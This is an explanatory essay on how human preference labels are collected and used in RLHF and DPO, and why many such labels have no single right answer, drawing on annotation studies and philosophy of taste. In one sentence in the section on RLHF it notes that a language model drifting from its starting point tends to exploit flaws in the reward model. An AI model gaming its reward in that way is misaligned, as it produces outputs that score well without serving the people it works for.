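# Why human preference data has no true labels, and what that means for learning from comparisons

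## What is a preference label, and how is it used in training?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect thousands or millions of these labels and train on them so that the models more often write the kind of response people chose. This practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its central calculation comes from supervised classification, in which a model learns to sort examples into categories.

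### Labels in ordinary classification

Suppose a hospital wants a model that separates malignant moles from benign ones in photographs. Doctors label each photograph with the answer the model should learn to give, 1 for malignant or 0 for benign. For each photograph, the model outputs a probability p that the mole is malignant, and a formula called the loss converts p and the label into a penalty. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. For a mole labeled malignant, the penalty is 0.01 if the model outputs 0.99 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.01. Training makes many small changes to the model's parameters that together lower the average penalty.

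The hospital keeps some of the photographs out of training, then runs the trained model on them and measures how often the category the model rates more probable matches the label. This share, the held-out accuracy, helps distinguish a model that has learned something general about moles from one that has memorised its training set.

The procedure assumes that a label reports a fact that exists independently of it. A mole is either malignant or not, however a doctor labels it, and a biopsy can show which. This fact is called the ground truth, and it can show whether the label is right. The label may be wrong because the doctor was tired or the photograph was blurred. Engineers call random errors of this kind label noise. Common remedies, such as taking a vote among several doctors or doing a biopsy in doubtful cases, are meant to make the labels more accurate.

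### From a prompt to a stored pair

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he asked two commercial models to write in February 2025. In one, the goldfish swims round a small bowl and carries the ocean in her heart. In the other, it has a three-second memory and finds every lap new. Suppose an annotator, the person who gives the labels, reads both and picks the poem about memory. The developer's database then holds a complete training example, made up of the prompt, the memory poem in a field named "chosen" and the ocean poem in a field named "rejected". *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and need not be correct or even good.

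Developers have collected such pairs in several ways. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for the model of that name. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model, and chose between them using written guidelines for either helpfulness or safety. Meta collected new batches weekly, using responses from the latest version of the model, because a scoring model trained on old responses quickly loses accuracy on new ones.

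In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had annotators hold whole conversations and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They largely let the annotators decide what "helpful" meant. For a second dataset, the annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, so the meaning of a choice depended on the instructions the annotators were given.

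*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six.

Comparisons avoid problems with two other ways of collecting human feedback. One is to have people write model answers and train on those. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, note that tone, politeness or creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The other is to ask for a score, say from 1 to 5, but scores from different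 people are comparable only if one annotator's 4 means the same as another's and each annotator's scale stays the same over time. A comparison needs no common scale. Touvron and colleagues chose the binary format for a more practical reason, which was that it let them collect the widest variety of prompts.

Ratings still have a secondary role, but the final data consists of pairs. According to Lambert, developers often keep ratings as extra information, and some datasets convert them into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

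Most interfaces ask annotators for more than which response they prefer. Meta's annotators also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure", and the developers then converted the records to pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Bai and colleagues also collected the strength of each preference, but used it only to drop comparisons with the weakest grade. They treated the rest as binary, with equal weight and no ties. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on preferences reduces them to pairs in this way.

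Reducing several judgments to one label can take several steps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, has three to five independent judgments of every pair, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The developers kept the three judgments closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Judgments of −1, +1 and +1 average one third, which rounds to zero, a tie. The developers left ties out of the reward model's training, so this pair would not be used, although two of the three annotators preferred the second response.

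### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give each response a score. Developers usually build it from a language model: they remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place one that outputs a single number, r. No annotator ever supplied such a number, so something has to connect scores to choices. The standard connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

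P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

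The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the goldfish poem about memory 1.2 and the one about the ocean 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the memory poem 69% of the time. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the database records the memory poem as chosen, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if it records the ocean poem. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that wasn't recorded, which is 0.31 if the memory poem was chosen and 0.69 if the ocean poem was.

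This is logistic regression. The simplest mole classifier describes each photograph by a list of numerical features x, multiplies them by weights w, and predicts "malignant" with probability σ(w·x). A simple reward model likewise describes each response by a list of features φ and gives it the score w·φ, so the scores of responses A and B differ by w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). If φ(A) − φ(B) replaces x, and the label is 1 when the annotator chose A and 0 when the annotator chose B, the mole classifier's cross-entropy loss becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, term for term. Liu and colleagues write out this equivalence and describe reward modelling as supervised learning with human preferences as the labels. A large reward model learns its features along with its weights, which makes it far more flexible than textbook logistic regression, but the last step and the loss are the same.

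Reward models can also be tested for accuracy on held-out comparisons. Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch and counted how often the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score.

Some developers put the discarded grades back into the loss. The Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score difference, and made the margin larger when the annotator had called the winner significantly better. With a margin of 1, the memory poem's 0.8-point lead falls 0.2 short, so the loss becomes −log σ(−0.2), about 0.80, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. Both methods make some labels count for more than others without changing which response counts as the winner.

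### From scores to a language model

In the classic form of RLHF, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far tends to produce responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. At this stage, the annotators' choices affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

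Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a mathematical fact about the goal just described. For any given scores, the ideal language model π gives a response y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

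loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

The language model's probabilities now serve as the scores. If training has doubled the probability of the memory poem and halved that of the ocean poem, and β is 0.1, the memory poem's implied lead is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points, which corresponds to a 53% chance that an annotator prefers it. DPO removes a stage of training and saves a good deal of computation, but it uses the same pairs, Bradley-Terry assumption and loss.

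### Human preference data in 2026

Human comparisons were central to training in 2022 but no longer are. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change through published training recipes. InstructGPT had one pipeline, from human demonstrations to a reward model to reinforcement learning. By late 2024, open recipes had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running code against its tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on this method for its R1 model. Several of the 2026 recipes train specialist models, largely by such methods, and then train one general model to imitate them.

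AI feedback has replaced part of the remaining human annotation, with a language model comparing the two responses, often guided by a list of written principles in its prompt. A newer variant uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a judge model scores one at a time and combines into a reward. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the judge, a limitation that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges.

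Preference data is still used for tasks where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot are hard to check automatically. For such tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF. When NVIDIA released its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in June 2026, it also published the reward model from the RLHF stage.

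It is less clear how many of the labels still come from people. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies. It found that they increasingly rely on model-generated data and that recent documents disclose little about how the companies collect human feedback. Lambert also says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The heavy dependence on RLHF is therefore better evidence that companies use the method than that people supply the labels. Human data is expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000), so companies have a reason to use less of it. But Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation, even though these companies had the strongest models to do it for them.

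With AI feedback, a model instead of a person judges each pair of responses, but the data can keep the same chosen and rejected fields. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can also convert rubric scores into preference labels. Automatic checks can produce labels too. In Lambert's example, the prompt is "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." One response obeys and the other begins with a capital letter, so a line of code can label the first as chosen and the second as rejected.

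The ocean pair and the goldfish pair can appear in the same dataset, and the training code handles them identically. The label on the ocean pair, like the label on the mole, is about a fact, and anyone can check whether it is correct. The label on the goldfish pair records an annotator's click, and it is much less clear what fact, if any, that click is about. The loss has the form used for true labels in both cases, so it penalises a reward model for favouring the poem the annotator didn't choose just as it would penalise a wrong diagnosis.

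## In what sense does a preference label have no right answer?

A label can be right or wrong only if it makes a specific claim. The label "malignant" on a photograph of a mole means that the mole is cancerous. "A is better" leaves open for whom and by what measure, and the stored record doesn't include either. The annotator's click could stand for at least four claims, which differ in what evidence could show the label is wrong and who could check it.

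| What "A is better" might state | What could show it wrong | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the responses, such as that A's arithmetic is correct and B's is not | The fact | Anyone able to look it up or work it out, whatever they think of the responses |
| The annotator's own liking: this person liked A more | Evidence of a slip, such as a skipped paragraph or a click on the wrong button | Mostly the annotator alone |
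| The result of applying a written guideline | The text of the guideline, set beside the two responses | Anyone who has the guideline |
| The opinion of a population: most members of some group would choose A | A survey of that group | Anyone who can pay for the survey |

### Three pairs and a biopsy

Suppose a user asks what a $100 jacket costs after a shop raises the price by 10% and then cuts the new price by 10%. Response A answers $99 and response B answers $100. The raised price is $110 and the cut takes off $11, so A is correct, and anyone with a calculator can show that an annotator who picked B was wrong. The philosopher Crispin Wright gives a similar case in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), where two diners agree on a 12 percent tip but arrive at different amounts, so at least one of them has made a mistake or used a faulty phone.

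Yet the same click on B can be correct on the other readings. If the annotator preferred B's friendlier tone, the label is correct as a record of her liking. If most people in a hurry would pick B, because a rise and a fall of 10% seem to cancel, it is correct as a record of popular opinion. A guideline about tone alone could favour B too. The jacket pair seems to have a right answer because almost everyone would want its label to be about the arithmetic alone.

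Another user asks whether to give his sister a gold or a silver necklace. Response A recommends silver in one sentence. Response B discusses price, care and the jewellery she already wears in three paragraphs, then leaves the choice to him. If everything in both replies is true, it is hard to name a further fact about the two texts that would make one better. Annotators also can't judge the replies by which one leads to the gift the sister enjoys more, because nobody observes that outcome. The sister may even be invented where annotators write the prompts themselves, as Meta's did for Llama 2.

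If a preference label reports what an annotator likes, opposite labels on the necklace pair can both be right. An annotator who likes short replies picks A, one who likes thorough replies picks B, and the labels don't contradict each other because they are about different people. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, argues that if "good" is subjective, we should ask how good a summary is for a particular individual. A guideline gives the necklace pair a single answer, but a different guideline can reverse it. A is right if the guideline is "prefer the shorter reply if both answer the question", but B is right if it is "prefer the more thorough reply". A survey also gives an answer, but that answer depends on who is surveyed, since teenagers might favour A and jewellers B.

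In the last pair, a user asks how to pick the lock on a front door. Response A refuses and suggests calling a locksmith, while response B explains the technique. The choice depends partly on whether the instructions work, how easily a burglar could find them elsewhere, and how many of the people who ask are locked out of their own homes. An annotator knows few of these facts. Someone who knew them all would still have to decide how much extra risk of burglary to accept in order to help the people who are locked out. Some philosophers hold that moral questions like this have true answers, but they can't offer a test that people on both sides would accept.

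An annotator may also want the instructions herself and still think that a public assistant should refuse. Whether she reports her own preference or that judgment depends on the question she thinks she is answering. A company policy on break-in techniques would determine which label is correct under that policy. A survey would show what most people in a group think the assistant should do, which is useful to know but doesn't prove them right.

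Medical labels also vary. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) points out that radiologists who label images for tumours disagree with one another, and that the same radiologist may assess an image differently the second time. But doctors who disagree about the photograph of the mole can agree beforehand that a biopsy will decide between them. A pathologist can misread the sample, but that is a mistake about the tissue, which a second pathologist or the later course of the disease may expose. The two annotators who disagree about the necklace have no similar test of the replies that both would accept in advance as decisive.

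### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

The designer of an annotation task can strongly influence what the labels mean. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to apply their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief, spelled out in the guidelines, instead of their own. A researcher studying what different people regard as hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

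Under prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Under descriptive annotation, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion, which the survey was meant to find, or it may be a mistake, and the two are hard to tell apart without a specified true label.

They illustrated the contrast with an experiment. Sixty annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive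 group and 72.5% in the control group. On Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15.

Impersonal wording alone didn't raise agreement. Annotators in the control group were asked about criteria, but they agreed no more than people reporting their feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The detailed guidelines raised agreement to 94%, but this shows only that people can apply a standard consistently. A company with a different definition of hate speech might get equally high agreement on different labels.

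Pursuing agreement among annotators can make labels worse at measuring what they were meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a research team that sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting its annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but their labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that result, even though every label could be correct under the team's rules.

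Preference datasets use both approaches. According to Kirk and colleagues, some projects write long guidelines to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible, and several of these still report low agreement. Others, including Anthropic's, leave the criteria to the annotators. Many projects fall in between, because no guideline covers every case and, as Röttger and colleagues note, annotators have to use their own judgment on the rest. A dataset can therefore contain both a refusal label based on a safety rule and a necklace label based on what someone liked.

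In principle, anyone with the guidelines can check a prescriptive label, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. A reviewer who disagrees with a label therefore can't tell whether the annotator misread a guideline, gave priority to another one, or found none that applied.

Descriptive labels have a different problem when they are meant to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about a single item takes dozens of annotators from that population, if not hundreds. One toxicity study they cite used 641 annotators and could cover only 15 examples. Sampling arithmetic supports their estimate. Suppose 70% of a population prefers the short necklace reply. With one annotator, the recorded share is either 0% or 100%. In a random sample of 20 people, it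 will usually fall between about 50% and 90%, and with 641 people, between roughly 66% and 74%.

The annotators in preference projects are rarely a random sample of any population, either. Most of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model, and in Anthropic's project 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey and recommends that developers start by defining the target population. Until the population is defined, no survey could show that "most people prefer A" is wrong, because it's unclear which people the claim covers.

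### Hume and Kölbel on taste

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether judgments of taste can be mistaken. Early in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume describes the view that they cannot. According to this view, a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different sentiments about the same object are all right, whereas only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true. A label that reports liking could then be wrong only if it was recorded incorrectly.

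Hume thinks this goes too far, and supports his case with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at both, but when the cask is empty, they find an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it. The two men had tasted something real. Hume concludes that some people judge better than others, and he locates the standard of taste in the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicacy, practice, wide experience of making comparisons and no prejudice. Similarly, an annotator who notices that the third paragraph of the necklace reply contradicts the first is a better judge of that reply than one who doesn't.

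But Hume also describes differences that remain among good judges. One person prefers conciseness, he writes, and another prefers "a copious, rich, and harmonious expression". He calls such preferences innocent and unavoidable, and says it is unreasonable to dispute them "because there is no standard, by which they can be decided". Choosing between a short and a long reply about a necklace is much like this. Hume's critics could rule out a bad reply of either length, but might still disagree about two good ones.

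Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), asks whether it is logically possible for one person to believe something and another to believe the opposite without either having made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse, after both have looked at plenty of work by each. There is a short argument that one of them must have made a mistake. It is a mistake to believe something untrue, and if Matisse is better, Felicity does so, while if he is not, Olivia does.

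Olivia might mean only "I prefer Matisse". Then nobody is wrong, but there is also no disagreement. Kölbel considers variants in which she means that Matisse ranks higher by the standard of her group, or of the experts her society recognises, which resemble the population and guideline readings of a label. He objects that these statements are not about which artist is better. After looking at more paintings, Olivia might decide that Matisse was never the better artist while still being sure that she used to prefer him, so the two beliefs can't be the same. Kölbel instead makes truth relative to a perspective. A person is mistaken only if they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective, and perspectives on art can differ. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, replies that the faultless disagreement found in matters of taste is compatible with a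 realist account, so it doesn't require truth to be relative.

Training on preferences doesn't require an answer to this dispute, because the developer can't check the necklace label under any of the positions. If Olivia's statement is about her own preference, its truth depends on her, and a record of two responses doesn't identify her. If its truth is relative to a perspective, the record leaves out the perspective. And if some fact makes one artist or one reply better, careful, well-informed people can miss it, and there is no available way to find out which of them did.

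### Contested labels in classification

Some researchers would object that the mole is a misleadingly easy comparison, since many classification tasks have no test like a biopsy to settle the label. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the assumption that every example has one correct interpretation. They asked people to label the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. One sentence stated that patients with severe renal failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a skin and organ disease. Some annotators labeled the relation "side effect" and others "cause". The official definitions distinguish the two, but most experts couldn't tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty propose "crowd truth", which means giving each sentence to many people (about 15 were enough in their tests) and keeping the distribution of answers. A sentence that splits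 the crowd is probably ambiguous, and a single label would hide that.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, whether because the item is ambiguous, the annotators genuinely disagree or several answers are correct. The term excludes errors, such as lapses of attention. In her view, a single ground truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, like "Does this image contain a bird?" or "What is the capital of Italy?", but often doesn't for questions like "Is this comment toxic?"

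These examples show that whether a label has a right answer doesn't depend on whether the task is classification or preference. A toxicity label could also report a feeling, apply a policy or sample a population, and it raises the same questions as the refusal label. Kraus and Kroll describe a scale that fits these cases better. At one end are tasks with observable answers, such as counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave room for reasonable disagreement, such as classifying an ambiguous image. At the other end are tasks with no single correct label, such as identifying sexist language, where annotators have to draw on their own background and beliefs. Annotators still make mistakes on these tasks, so not every label is a good one.

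The more sweeping versions of the objection are less convincing. Aroyo and Welty write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", but their analysis depends on some labels being wrong. They criticise medical experts for using prior knowledge to mark relations that a sentence didn't express, and they score annotators to identify those whose work is poor. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that the idea of ground truth leads researchers to dismiss disagreement as noise. One of its examples is a study of Twitter posts from Chicago in which community members labelled more posts as aggressive than students did. The review says that the students "underestimated" the aggression, which implies there was something to estimate. If the residents recognised threats that the students missed, their disagreement was partly about what the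 posts meant, and local knowledge could help settle it.

Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a human construction, and they are right that people make choices in constructing one. A well-known dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its creators put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. They could have used a third class instead. But once the question is whether a species is poisonous, the mushroom's chemistry determines the answer, and testing it could show that some of those cautious labels are wrong. People also chose the criteria for the necklace replies, but the labels for those replies can't be corrected in this way.

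The difference is one of degree, and a preference dataset can include comparisons from across the whole scale, with the jacket near one end and the necklace near the other. Asking which response is better overall adds another difficulty, because the annotator has to combine several qualities into one choice. Xu and colleagues list accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone among the qualities annotators weigh differently. Two annotators could agree that response A is slightly more accurate and response B much easier to follow, and still choose differently. Measuring accuracy and clarity more carefully wouldn't settle how much of one to give up for the other.

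### Preferences that rest on facts

An objection from the other direction is that many pairs plainly do have a ground truth. The jacket pair does, and so do the mathematics pairs Lambert describes, which developers build by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one.

Facts also matter in less clear-cut pairs. Suppose the long necklace reply claims that silver never tarnishes, and an annotator picks it because she finds that useful to know. Silver does tarnish, so she chose the reply for a false reason and might change her choice if she learned this. Kölbel allows for such cases in matters of taste. A man who judges one actress prettier than another because he has forgotten what the second looked like has made an ordinary mistake, which a photograph can correct.

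A label given for a false reason isn't necessarily wrong. The annotator might still prefer the long reply after learning about tarnish, because it made her think about what the sister wears. Her label was right if it reports what she liked, but wrong if it applies a guideline that ranks accuracy first. Kirk and colleagues find a similar mixture in honesty, which is often treated as an objective quality. Whether a response gives references for its claims is fairly clear-cut, but how much more a reader trusts it because of them varies from person to person.

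This suggests testing a pair by asking whether the annotators would all choose the same response if they had read both attentively, knew the relevant facts and had the same question in mind. If they would, their earlier disagreement had a correctable cause. If they would still disagree, no remaining fact about the responses could show either side wrong. They would readily agree on the jacket pair and probably still disagree on the necklace pair. The refusal pair is harder to predict, since people who disagree about it may differ over facts, values or both. Running the test on real annotators is harder still, because an ordinary preference label doesn't record what the person knew or noticed.

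### What "no right answer" means

Preference labels lack a right answer only in a limited sense. For many pairs, no fact about the two responses alone can show that the recorded choice is wrong. A fact about an annotator, a guideline or a population could show this, but only after someone has decided which of these the label is about. Many datasets don't specify this, or specify it for only some pairs.

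Even a label that passes every check only compares the two responses the annotator saw, and both may be wrong. If the answers to the jacket question had been $98 and $100, both would be a dollar off the only correct answer, $99, and arithmetic could not be used to choose between them. Kirk and colleagues found that most projects give annotators no way to say that neither response is good, which they consider a particular problem when the task is to judge harm. A curt, unhelpful refusal can be preferred to dangerous instructions but rejected in favor of a refusal that gives the locksmith's number. It would then be labeled "chosen" in one record and "rejected" in another, and both labels could be right.

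## How much do annotators disagree, and is it taste or mistake?

Developers measure inter-annotator agreement by giving the same pairs of responses to two or more annotators and counting how often they make the same choice. In preference projects, this rate has usually been between 60% and 80%. Part of this agreement is expected by chance, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

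### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 200 pairs and have to choose the first or the second response each time.

| | Ben chose the first | Ben chose the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chose the first | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Ana chose the second | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 146 pairs, or 73%. Each of them chose the first response half the time, so if their choices were unrelated, both would choose it on about a quarter of the pairs and both would reject it on another quarter. Chance alone would therefore produce 50% agreement. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators get from that level towards perfect agreement:

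κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, so their agreement is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect.

Chance agreement is higher when annotators share a habit. If Ana and Ben both chose the longer response 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of the pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, includes an extreme case, a check of its materials in which two people agreed on 97.75% of the judgments. Almost all the judgments fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. Kappa can also be too harsh. If Ana and Ben choose long responses because they both like detail, it counts part of their shared taste as chance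 agreement.

Neither number shows how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Agreement of 73% could mean that, on every pair, 84% of annotators would choose the same response, or that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and splits evenly on the other 54%. Two annotators per pair aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

### Published agreement rates

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that annotators comparing summaries agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data. For OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, the annotators who supplied the training labels agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group hired without the screening test agreed about 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that the company's researchers agreed with their annotators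 on only about 63% of comparisons. The researchers had selected annotators mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and hadn't filtered them on agreement. If the choices were evenly balanced, 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

The summary project gives a reason to doubt that careless workers explain these rates. On one subset of its data, the researchers who designed the task agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the annotators they hired 77% of the time.

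More recent open-ended comparisons show similar disagreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with "no preference" as an option. The students gave the same answer on 59% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer. On the remaining 19%, the students chose opposite responses.

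Projects that ask narrower questions tend to report higher agreement. Annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of legal questions with reference answers, followed a rubric and reached about 80% agreement, though the check covered only 5% of 1,331 pairs. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, also reports close to 80% agreement for human annotators on 300 samples, and compares this with rates of 60% to 75%. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged each pair by an explicit written criterion and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70. Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance, and it allows for any number of annotators.

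Omni-Reward also removed 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Such filtering makes annotators seem to agree more than they did. The original release of HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, left out pairs with high disagreement, so researchers needed the discarded judgments to study what the annotators had disagreed about.

### The disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

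*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released and analysed the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously been available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. They said whether one response was significantly or slightly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators. They scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores into preferences, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

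The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

These shares depend partly on how many people judged each pair. If every annotator independently had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular response, two annotators would agree 73% of the time, but four would be unanimous about half the time. The two datasets also differ in how preferences were collected, so the gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that HelpSteer2's annotators had more similar tastes.

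The researchers set aside a sample of 500 MultiPref pairs for testing. On 127 of them, the majority chose a response and no annotator preferred the other one. On 141, most annotators called a tie. Preferences diverged on 178. On 74 of those, or about one in seven of all 500 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other.

The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. On MultiPref's five-point scale, "A is significantly better" and "B is significantly better" are four steps apart, so that disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means weighted disagreement was still 73% of what chance would have produced for MultiPref and 61% for HelpSteer2.

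To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. The list includes a version of the necklace question that a real user asked.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
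| Verbosity | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two comparisons of Chinese hot pots, one as a numbered list and one under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
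| Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other lists ways to do it | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Given a sum in garbled spelling, one response says it can't be evaluated and the other tries to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response refuses and the other helps | 5% | 4% |
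| Two kinds of refusal | Two responses object in different ways to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Asked a question about group theory, the responses recommend two different algorithms, neither of which does the job | 14% | 24% |

The frequencies add up to about 160% in each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes. The necklace responses, for instance, could differ in format as well as length. The causes also depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which helps explain why refusals caused so many more disagreements in MultiPref.

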